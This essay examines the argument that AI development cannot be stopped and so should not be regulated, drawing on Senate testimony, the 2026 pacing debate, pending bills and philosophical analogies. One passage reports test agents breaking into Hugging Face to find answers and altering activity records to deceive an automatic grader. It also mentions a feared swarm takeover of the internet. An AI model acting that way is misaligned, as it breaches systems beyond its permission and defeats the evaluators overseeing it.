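# The argument that AI development cannot be stopped and so should not be regulated

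## The argument and who makes it

The inevitability argument is that AI development will continue regardless of the law, so legislatures should not pass laws to restrain it. Company executives, senators and President Donald Trump have each used parts of it in American debates since 2023, mostly against proposals to slow or halt the training of new AI models.

The laws in dispute mainly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A company trains such a model by using software to adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on very large amounts of data. Training uses computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations. Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Two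 American bills described below apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need about 3,000 years to reach 10^26, and 10,000 chips would need about four months. A legal cutoff of this kind, called a compute threshold, excludes nearly everyone who works with AI except a small number of companies and state bodies, called frontier developers.

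### The premises

People who use the argument seldom set out all of it at once. Put as strongly as their statements allow, it runs as follows.

1. Many companies and several countries have, or can get, the knowledge, chips and data for building more capable AI, and the commercial and military rewards for doing so are enormous.
2. A law binds only the actors within its reach who obey it, and no authority can compel every capable actor in the world.
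3. The remaining actors will carry on, and will reach the same capabilities nearly as soon as the obedient ones would have.
4. The law will therefore not keep the technology or its dangers out of the world. It will mostly change who builds it first.
5. Those who carry on are likely to be less careful or more hostile than those who obey, while the obedient give up both the benefits and their lead.
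6. Conclusion: the legislature should not pass the law.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, supports regulation, but he has given one of the clearest statements of the argument's early premises. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) received before its publication in late January 2026, he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right mix of data and computation. If one company held back, he argued, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic world held back, authoritarian states would keep going, and he could see no way to enforce an agreement on them. He thought the technology became inevitable when the transistor was invented, or perhaps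 when humans learned to control fire.

Amodei accepted premises 1 to 4 for the world as a whole but still wanted a good deal of law. He proposed denying autocracies chips and chip-making equipment to give democratic countries a few years' buffer in which to build more carefully. He also wanted a common legal framework for the companies inside those democratic countries.

Other writers reject the premise that AI development cannot be stopped. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, holds that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. He argues that new technologies develop in whatever direction the money is, and that regulation changes where the money is by rewarding some uses and punishing others.

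### Kinds of rule

"Regulation" covers rules that ask for very different things, and the argument bears on them unequally.

| Kind of rule | What a frontier developer must do | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Publish safety plans, report incidents | None directly, though compliance costs time and money |
| Testing duty | Have its models tested, often by outsiders | Some delay while the tests run |
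| Licence | Obtain permission before training or release | Stops any model that the authority refuses |
| Pacing | Keep the growth of capabilities slow enough for safety work to keep up | Slower, without a halt |
| Pause | Stop training more capable models for a set time or until a condition is met | A halt, then a restart |
| Ban | Never build or release what the law names | A permanent halt for whatever the ban covers |

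Utah's HB 286 was a disclosure bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. Those developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and their employees would have gained whistleblower protection.

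In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed mandatory testing and something close to a licence for AI models. According to a summary, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), he modelled the proposal on the US aviation regulator, with outside testers examining every model above a compute threshold for dangers such as help with bioweapons and loss of control, and the government able to block an unsafe release.

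The best-known call for a pause is a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence.

Premise 3 is strongest against pauses and bans. These are meant to delay or prevent some capability, and they fail if another actor supplies it on the old schedule. The premise also counts against pacing, but less so, because pacing requires developers to give up less. A disclosure duty is meant to tell the public and the government what the covered developers are doing, and it can still do that if a foreign rival publishes nothing. To use the inevitability argument against a disclosure duty, someone also has to claim that compliance will slow the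 covered companies enough for others to gain on them.

In practice, opponents have also fought lighter rules. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

The most detailed study of the argument in a legislature is Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). Leach analysed about 15 hours of recorded testimony from six hearings on AI oversight, held by a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 and 2024. She went through the testimony statement by statement and grouped passages into themes to identify shared understandings of AI. She found three that industry witnesses voiced often and senators took up: that AI promises tremendous benefits,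 that AI is inevitable, and that American companies building AI advance the country's values and interests, which she calls AI nationalism.

William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, was the most blunt witness about inevitability. "The AI genie is already out of the bottle," he told the senators, because the algorithms are public and anyone can send software around the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, was less direct. He contrasted his company's practice of releasing models step by step, so that people and institutions have time to adjust, with a plan to "build a super powerful AI system in secret" and release it all at once. Leach concedes that Altman never says AI is inevitable, but she reasonably infers that he assumes it, because in the choice he offers, the system gets built either way and only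 the manner of release is open.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the pause that some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Two signatories of the 2023 letter, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified at the same hearing. Blumenthal was holding hearings on how to legislate, so his remark dismissed a pause but left other rules open. Some industry witnesses also asked for limited rules. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI but not the technology itself.

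Leach thinks the industry contradicts itself when its representatives describe AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that anything beyond light regulation would make it stagnate. An industry witness could answer that AI is unstoppable worldwide but that regulation could make it stagnate in America, and Dally did urge the senators to preserve the US lead.

The study has limits as evidence. Leach openly criticizes the industry, gives representative examples but no frequencies, and counts 21 witnesses in one place and 16 (ten of them from industry) in another. The study shows who used the argument in the Senate, but it is harder to tell from testimony alone how much the argument swayed the senators.

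### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and this time he asked for a slowdown. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He attributed this mainly to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more of the work of building their successors.

His other reason was a July incident described in *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on hacking tasks when its agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, began to communicate through a shared software repository. Together they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they expected to find answers, and then altered records of their activity to deceive the automatic grader. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within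 six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet.

Pacing, as he uses the word, does not mean halting training. It means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives a standing team of outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic bound itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
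2. Democratic coordination. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would need government support, because competition law may forbid them.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, he calls regulating all US frontier companies the most effective method, because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate.

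Amodei still thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have done little with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and studying them for alignment risks (the risks of AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks even one or two extra years would be worth having now, because researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he has kept part of his January view and accepts that America's lead over China limits how far democratic countries can pace themselves.

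Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. The Indian Express article *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected this and other replies. A day later Altman added that he would welcome federal safety requirements but that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. OpenAI had already paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI and had signed the 2023 letter, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that a slower pace was needed.

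Trump has refused to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes his main reason: "Whoever wins AI, wins." He said the United States leads China and he wants to keep it that way. He also called the warnings a hoax and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. But according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*, he granted that government "can put guardrails" on new technology, while insisting that "negative forces" exaggerate the risks. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *ترامب يرفض فرملة الذكاء الاصطناعي.. والصين في قلب السباق* adds that he thinks existing law gives the government the tools it needs. It also reports that an executive order he signed on 2 June set up voluntary government testing of some models before release and expressly ruled out a licensing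 system.

Only part of this is the inevitability argument. The point about China falls under premises 3 and 5. The claim that the dangers are a hoax is separate, because it would count against regulation even if the US government could stop AI development everywhere.

Others also opposed a legislated slowdown for their own reasons. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, suspected regulatory capture, in which established firms obtain rules that handicap newer rivals, and told worried companies to slow down without asking permission. The American Conservative likewise predicted a cartel, with compliance costs that only rich incumbents could afford. Karpf, who does want the industry regulated, objected to letting the leading AI company help set the pace of development.

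The proposal found little support abroad. In *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, Hsiao (2026) reports that Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy and that European governments said a halt was not an option.

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The companies agreed to keep internal controls on their models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor, and send the reports to a board committee.

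Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it does not settle who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. The accord does say that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each company grading its own. After the meeting, Amodei repeated Trump's line about winning and called it very important, then said that the risks were real and that how to address them was still under discussion.

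### Congress in early December 2026

Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI by then, and some of its members doubted that it could. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) quotes the Republican senator Rick Scott, who listed Congress's failures on budgets and election security and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

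The most developed House proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, and as introduced it would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would require disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

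Much of the argument in Washington is therefore about which government should make the rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a 1 December debate in which a technology trade association, a privacy group and Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, agreed that AI needs more oversight. The trade association wanted one national standard, but Fiefia wanted states to stay free to act. He plans to bring his bill back in the coming session.

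Proposals for a full stop are also before Congress. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) reports that Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence permanently, and that a new group called Irreplaceable had begun a campaign, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, to halt all frontier development. In a September poll, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. The report finds no clear consensus among lawmakers on what a final bill should include. Any bill would also need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, and the Democrats will fall short of that in both.

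## Working out which claim is being made

People who call AI inevitable may mean any of five different things. Some are reasons against a permanent ban but are irrelevant to a duty to publish safety plans, and evidence that refutes one may not refute another. Anyone answering the argument has to work out which claim the speaker is making before looking for evidence.

### Five claims

The arrival claim is that whatever can be built will eventually be built. It holds only if research continues and somebody with enough money and skill still wants the result. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find a strong and a weak form of the claim in writing about advanced AI. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, made the strong claim in 1983. He wrote that technology would certainly transform humanity radically, an event he called the Singularity, and that we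 could be surer it would happen than how. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the weaker claim that such a transformation is likely, provided that current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Fisher and Severini think the strong form needs a great deal of argument to support it, because it rests on a theory of history that no technical knowledge of AI can confirm. It is also hard to refute because it gives no date.

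The race claim is that competition leaves each developer no choice but to continue. Vinge added this reasoning in 1993, arguing that superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would do anything to build them first. The claim holds only if each developer is better off continuing whatever the others do, which rivalry alone does not guarantee. Suppose two companies can each race or hold back. Each would most like to race alone, then for both to hold back, then for both to race, and would least like to hold back alone. Each will then race whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with their third choice. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose each company fears a rushed model so much that its first choice is for both to hold back. Racing is then the best choice only if the other company races, and each would hold back if it were confident that the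 other would too.

Which of these games AI developers are in is a question of fact. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complains that people assume the first. She points out that people around the world eat hardly any sand, even without a treaty against it, because nearly everyone can see that eating it is a bad idea. Amodei's and Altman's promises of September 2026 fit the second game better, although a promise to slow down together is easier to make than to keep. In either game, the race claim is a poor objection to a rule that binds all the competitors, since a company that races only because its rivals do has a reason to want such a rule.

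The replacement claim, which Amodei made in his January essay, is that if we stop, someone else will take our place. This requires a substitute that has the staff, chips and data, that would reach the same point at nearly the same time, and that was not already doing all it could. A rival already working as hard as it can cannot work harder because an American company has stopped, though it may gain the company's customers, investors and engineers. If China is already racing at full speed, that is a reason to expect it to get there on its own schedule. That would be enough to defeat a permanent American ban, but the schedule might be years behind the American one.

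The enforcement claim is that the rule cannot be enforced. Dally's point about how easily software crosses borders is an example. The claim concerns actors that the rule covers but that ignore it. A Chinese laboratory outside the reach of American law is not one of them, and better policing in America would not affect it. How far the claim is true depends on what the rule forbids. Copying an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, leaves little trace. A large training run is harder to hide because it needs so many chips, and no company can sell a model to the public in secret.

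The last claim is that the rule will bind only careful developers. Grace reports a version from the blogger Scott Alexander, who worried that criticism of AI companies mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful of them, so that reckless companies develop the technology first. This is true only if careful developers are more likely to obey the rule, careless ones can evade it, and the careful ones are close enough to the lead that slowing them down matters. The rule must also require more than careful developers already do. If it only requires tests they already run, most of its burden falls on the others.

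| Claim | Rules it counts against | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever can be built will be built | Permanent bans | A feasible and valuable technology that nobody builds for generations, while research goes on around it |
| Competition forces everyone's hand | Voluntary promises and one-country pauses, but not rules that bind all the competitors | Developers that slow down when they could have gone on, and rivals that do the same |
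| If we stop, someone else takes our place | Pauses, bans and refused licences, and pacing to a lesser degree | A developer's withdrawal after which the capability comes much later or not at all |
| The rule cannot be enforced | Rules on copying and private use, much more than rules on large training runs or public release | Authorities that catch most of those who break a comparable rule |
| The rule will bind only the careful | Any rule that is costly to obey, and voluntary codes most of all | Careless developers that change their conduct because of the rule |

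Speakers often switch between these claims within a few sentences. An opponent of regulation may say that nobody could enforce a limit on training, then, when told that inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, answer that China would go ahead anyway. That may well be right, but it is the replacement claim, and evidence about American data centres cannot settle it.

### From "it will happen" to "do not regulate"

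Even if the arrival claim is true and superintelligence will exist some day, concluding that a legislature should pass no law requires the further premise that a law is worth passing only if it prevents the technology from ever existing. Hardly any law on technology has that purpose. Cars would have spread with or without seat-belt laws, but the laws still saved lives.

"It will happen" leaves open when it will happen, who will do it and how safely. Bans are meant to stop a technology from arriving at all. Pauses and pacing affect when it arrives, and controls on chip exports affect who develops it first. Testing requirements, disclosure requirements and licences are meant to make development safer, though refusing a licence also delays it. Even people who take arrival for granted argue over these other questions. According to an Atlantic Council article on the think tank's AI commission,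 the important debate is now whether America and its partners can guide AI's "inevitable advance", rather than whether or how fast AI will advance.

Bostrom has stated the arrival claim more carefully than most. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines his conjecture as the claim that people will eventually obtain every physically possible technological capability if scientific and technological development continues. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom restricts it to important basic capabilities. He allows that it could be false, because some capabilities might be too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, and others might be achievable but never pursued, even if research in general continued.

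The conjecture is about what people will be able to do, and different machines, some safer than others, might give them the same ability. It leaves open when they will gain that ability, who will build the machines, and what accidents might happen on the way. So someone can accept it in full and still think that the next ten years of AI policy matter a great deal.

Bostrom does think so, and he pairs the conjecture with a principle of differential technological development. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's argument, gives the principle as a rule to slow dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final), and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce such risks. The order of inventions can matter even when the final list is fixed. For example, a cheap method of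 designing dangerous viruses and a very fast method of making vaccines might both be on their way. People would have a defence ready if the vaccines came three years before the viruses, but would spend three years without one if they came three years after. A law that delayed the viruses or hurried the vaccines could save a great many lives without permanently preventing either invention. Amodei's case for pacing has the same form, with methods for making models safe in place of the vaccines.

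The principle is harder to apply to AI than to viruses and vaccines. One general-purpose model may help with both, and researchers learn to control capable models partly by studying them. A law that slowed safety research as much as everything else would leave the order unchanged. Grace lists further objections, which she does not share. Some people in AI safety have told her that fast progress now makes for smoother progress later. Others think that safety work is most useful just before the dangerous system exists, so an early delay would add time when safety work is less useful. Advanced AI might also reduce other risks to humanity by more than the risk it adds. These are serious objections to particular delays, but each is a claim about the effects of changing the schedule, so anyone who makes one concedes that policy can change it.

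Delay can also do harm. Delaying a technology by two years loses two years of net benefit if the technology does more good than harm from the day it arrives, and avoids two years of net harm if it does the opposite. Even if AI development is inevitable, that doesn't show whether AI does more good than harm.

Grace suspects that people jump from "it will happen" to "do nothing" because they tend to treat any non-zero force as unlimited. If nobody can stall AI for ever, they conclude that nobody can stall it at all, and if a regulation would miss some dangerous projects, they conclude that it is worthless. She calls this diagnosis "very possibly" unfair. It fits anyone who offers no estimate of how long regulation would delay AI, but not an opponent who has estimated the delay and found it too short to justify regulating.

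In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom observed that when a government proposes to cut funding for a risky field, researchers object that the work will go ahead elsewhere. But when it proposes to increase their funding, hardly anyone objects that the money is wasted because other countries would do the same work anyway. If public decisions cannot affect how fast a field moves, more funding cannot speed it up. Bostrom thought self-interest was a plausible explanation for this inconsistency, but he also saw a respectable one, which is that a country may gain from having the work done at home even if the world as a whole gets it no sooner. An American politician who wants to subsidise AI without restraining it can give that answer, but the argument is then about which country leads rather than whether anyone can stop AI.

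### Futility and perversity

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman examined two centuries of arguments against reform, from attacks on the French Revolution to attacks on the welfare state, and found three that recurred. The futility thesis is that a reform will change nothing that matters. The perversity thesis is that it will worsen what it was meant to improve, as when critics of poor relief said that it produced more paupers. The jeopardy thesis is that the reform is not worth making because it would endanger some earlier achievement.

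All three appear in the debate on AI. The arrival and enforcement claims are futility arguments. The claim that a rule will bind only careful developers is a perversity argument, because a law passed to make AI safer would supposedly leave AI to the least safe developers. Warnings that regulation would make America lose its lead are jeopardy arguments.

Hirschman pointed out that futility and perversity are hard to reconcile, although people often argue both. A reform can be futile only if society is governed by deep laws that political action barely affects, whereas it can be perverse only if society is so easily disturbed that a modest measure pushes it in an unintended direction. An opponent who says that a pause would have no effect on AI, and also that it would hand AI to reckless developers, is making incompatible assumptions about how society responds to policy.

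The opponent can reconcile the two claims by saying that the pause would be futile because it wouldn't change whether or roughly when the technology arrives, and perverse because it would change who builds it for the worse. That position is consistent, and it is close to the strongest version of the inevitability argument's premises. But the opponent has then accepted that laws have some power over who leads, which makes the dispute one about how to design the law. If a law can move the lead from careful developers to careless ones, a differently drafted law might move it the other way or slow both groups together. Amodei draws that conclusion when he asks for controls on chip exports alongside rules at home.

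Hirschman did not think that classifying these arguments refuted them. He accepted that reforms sometimes do nothing or backfire, but objected to people assuming in advance that they would. He also found reformers making similar claims, including that history was on their side and so resisting change was useless. The claim that AI is unstoppable is closer to this last one than to anything conservatives said about poor relief, because the people who make it usually favour the change they call unstoppable.

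### "If I don't, someone else will"

The replacement claim is older than AI, and philosophers have mostly studied it as an excuse that individuals give. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973, with J. J. C. Smart), Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and says he cannot accept. The colleague answers that the laboratory will continue even if George refuses, and that the post will then go to a man without George's scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

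If only consequences count, George should take the job. His family gains, and the weapons advance more slowly if he does the work than if the zealot does. Grace has heard a similar argument about AI, that people worried about safety should work at the companies building the most capable models because they can push for safer choices there.

Williams objected that this reasoning leaves too little room for the fact that George himself would be doing the work. He thought that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do, which we don't have for what we fail to prevent others from doing. He considered it an attack on George's integrity for a theory to require him to set aside his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make that the efficient course.

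Jonathan Glover took up the excuse two years later in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He used his best-known example to answer the thought that one person's part is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits come upon a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bowl, and every villager goes hungry. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the difference any one bandit makes, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that a harm too small to perceive still counts as a fraction of the whole.

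That answers a company that calls its own contribution to a dangerous race negligible, but not George, whose refusal would leave the research to continue without him, perhaps faster. Glover found this form of the excuse harder to dismiss. He looked for an answer mainly in side effects, such as the example a refusal sets for others. He was wary of the view that a person should keep out of a wrong whatever the consequences for everyone else, because it can put that person's moral purity above other people's lives.

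One can also question the facts, because Williams stipulated that the replacement was certain, and in life it seldom is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the zealot takes the job, and that he would advance the weapons 20% faster than George. Then George's refusal leads on average to 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times the progress he would have made himself, so refusing makes things slightly worse. If the chance is 75%, the figure is 0.9, and refusing helps. With the zealot 20% faster, refusing helps whenever the chance is below about 83%. The older chemist's argument therefore depends on a good estimate of the chance, and he has a motive to guess high. George's refusal may also leave the post empty for months, and a laboratory that good chemists keep turning down has to pay more or hire worse ones.

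The excuse has a further problem if everyone reasons as George's colleague does. A hundred chemists may each accept the job because they correctly expect the others to accept, yet the laboratory would have no staff if they all refused. No chemist can bring that about alone, but a legislature can, at least within its own borders, because a law forbidding the work stops both George and his domestic replacements from doing it. The excuse is therefore much weaker against a law than against a single resignation. It becomes strong again only when the country is in George's position and the possible replacements are foreign states and companies. There are far fewer of those than there are chemists, and one can examine each of them.

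Williams's reply is somewhat weaker when applied to legislation. A person may refuse to take part in something even when refusing achieves nothing, but citizens can fairly ask a legislature what benefits justify a law's burdens. The case for a law therefore has to rest mainly on whether others would do the work that the law prevents.

### A forecast that alters choices

A forecast that AI development will continue also gives companies a reason to continue it. A company that believes its rivals will never slow down has a motive to speed up, and when its rivals see that, they have one too. Fisher and Severini make this point about belief in transformative AI, which they think creates pressure to move first. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (*Technology and Society*, 2026) gives an earlier example. In August 1939, Albert Einstein wrote to President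 Roosevelt, warning that atomic bombs might be possible and hinting at German interest in uranium. The United States built the bomb to beat Germany to it, but Germany never mounted a sustained effort to build one.

The missile gap of 1957 to 1961 is better documented, because American intelligence agencies wrote their forecasts down. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. That December, the agencies forecast in a National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviets would have up to ten prototype missiles sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By August 1958 they were forecasting 100 operational missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, after satellite photographs came in, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.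 The number usually given today is four, fewer than the United States had at the time.

In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and for twice the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen in silos. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that year that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans, and that each side's build-up had provoked the other's. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union did have more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

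So a false forecast about a rival helped to produce something like the race it described, though how much it contributed is uncertain. Both missile programmes were under way before Kennedy took office, and McNamara had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, a month before the request to Congress. Military rivalry, industry and domestic politics would have produced many of those missiles anyway. The episode is also an imperfect analogy for AI, because the Soviet missiles were largely imaginary in 1960, while Chinese AI companies in 2026 have capable models. It is good evidence that governments can badly overestimate a rival and spend heavily on the mistake, but not that anyone is overestimating China now.

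Forecasts might also affect the public by making people content with whatever they expect. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested this in the week before the American presidential election of 2000. They gave 288 people a short text containing expert forecasts, which ranged from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush. Republicans and Democrats both tended to rate a candidate's victory as more desirable when they had read that it was more likely, even if they opposed him, though the shift in Democrats' ratings of Bush fell short of statistical significance. People without a party did not show this tendency. In a second experiment, 203 Stanford students read that a change in tuition fees had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of happening. They minded a large increase less when it was more likely,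 and liked a large cut less when it was unlikely. For small changes, the likelihood had no such effect.

Later work complicates this. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told 76 students about lower speed limits in cities. Compared with a group that had read nothing about a decision, students viewed the limits more favourably if they read that the limits would definitely come into force, but less favourably if they read that the limits would come in if officials voted for them, as they probably would. The same pattern appeared among 258 Americans who read about a ban on using mobile phones while driving. People accepted a restriction when it was certain but resisted it when there was even a small chance of escaping it. If people respond to AI in the same way, telling the public that it is almost unstoppable could stiffen opposition to it.

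These experiments provide only limited evidence. Once divided by condition and party, the groups were small, with about 20 people each in the election study and fewer in the tuition study. The experiments measured opinions on a scale minutes after people had read a paragraph, and none of them concerned AI. The effect, if real, would also help supporters of regulation. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes three field studies by Kristin Laurin. In one, people in San Francisco viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles more favorably just after it began than others had just before. An AI law might likewise be more popular once it took effect.

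The research closest to the subject comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how campaigners should talk about social issues. Its *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) identifies two unhelpful storylines about AI, "inevitable progress" and AI as an autonomous threat, and advises campaigners not to portray AI as unstoppable. The advice is based on its longer study, *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), in which researchers told participants in focus groups and interviews that AI finds patterns in data and is not aware in the way humans are. The researchers report that some participants who had begun by saying that AI thinks for itself and might take over came to talk about it as a technology people can control.

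This is weak evidence that calling AI unstoppable reduces demand for regulation. According to FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement* (2026), the project covered 8,255 people, but only 36 were in the focus groups and 100 in the interviews. Most of the rest answered surveys between July 2022 and March 2023, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. Those surveys tested messages about what AI is and the bias in it, not the effect of calling AI unstoppable. Reassuring people that AI will not take over might even reduce support for some regulation, because they may lose their main reason for wanting a pause, even as they become more willing to support rules on biased data.

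Late in 2026 a FrameWorks writer went further in an opinion piece for The Contrarian. The writer quotes two Democratic senators, Ruben Gallego and Chris Van Hollen, who had said that Congress cannot keep up with AI, and argues that such talk breeds defeat until "prophecy produces itself". The writer offers no data for this. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, finds something similar in essays that Altman and Amodei published in 2024. The essays present advanced AI as the next stage of history and hardly mention slower or differently governed development. But Barkett analysed only the texts, and he says his method cannot show whether readers were persuaded. The September poll gives some reason for doubt, because most Americans still thought AI was developing too fast after three years of hearing that it is unstoppable.

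## Checking whether the technology would arrive anyway

Nobody can observe the future of AI, so people who say that whatever can be built will be built have to rely on history. They point to inventions that several people made independently and to how rivals pressure one another to adopt new weapons and machines. Their critics point to technologies that governments or scientists delayed, abandoned or never started.

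### Independent invention

"Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus. Four astronomers found sunspots in 1611. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025). If Bell had died the year before, the world would probably have had telephones at about the same time.

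Ogburn and Thomas attributed such coincidences to the state of existing knowledge. An invention mostly combines things people already have, so once the parts are available and enough people want the result, somebody will put them together. Kelly (2010), who makes a modern case for inevitability, quotes their example: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

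*Classics in Historiography of Science* relates that the sociologist Robert Merton took the idea further in 1961, proposing that all discoveries are in principle multiple, including those that seem to have had only one discoverer. For example, the physicist Henry Cavendish left many of his findings unpublished, and other scientists later rediscovered them. Merton thought that a genius does alone what many lesser scientists would otherwise have done between them.

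In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed. If funders cut the number of people working on a problem, he wrote, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval".

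A law that removes most of the teams working on a problem can delay a solution even if it can't reach all of them. Suppose 20 teams each have an independent 10% chance of solving the problem in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. With five teams it is 41%, and with one it is 10%. Real AI companies are not independent, since they hire one another's staff and read one another's papers, so these figures only illustrate the principle.

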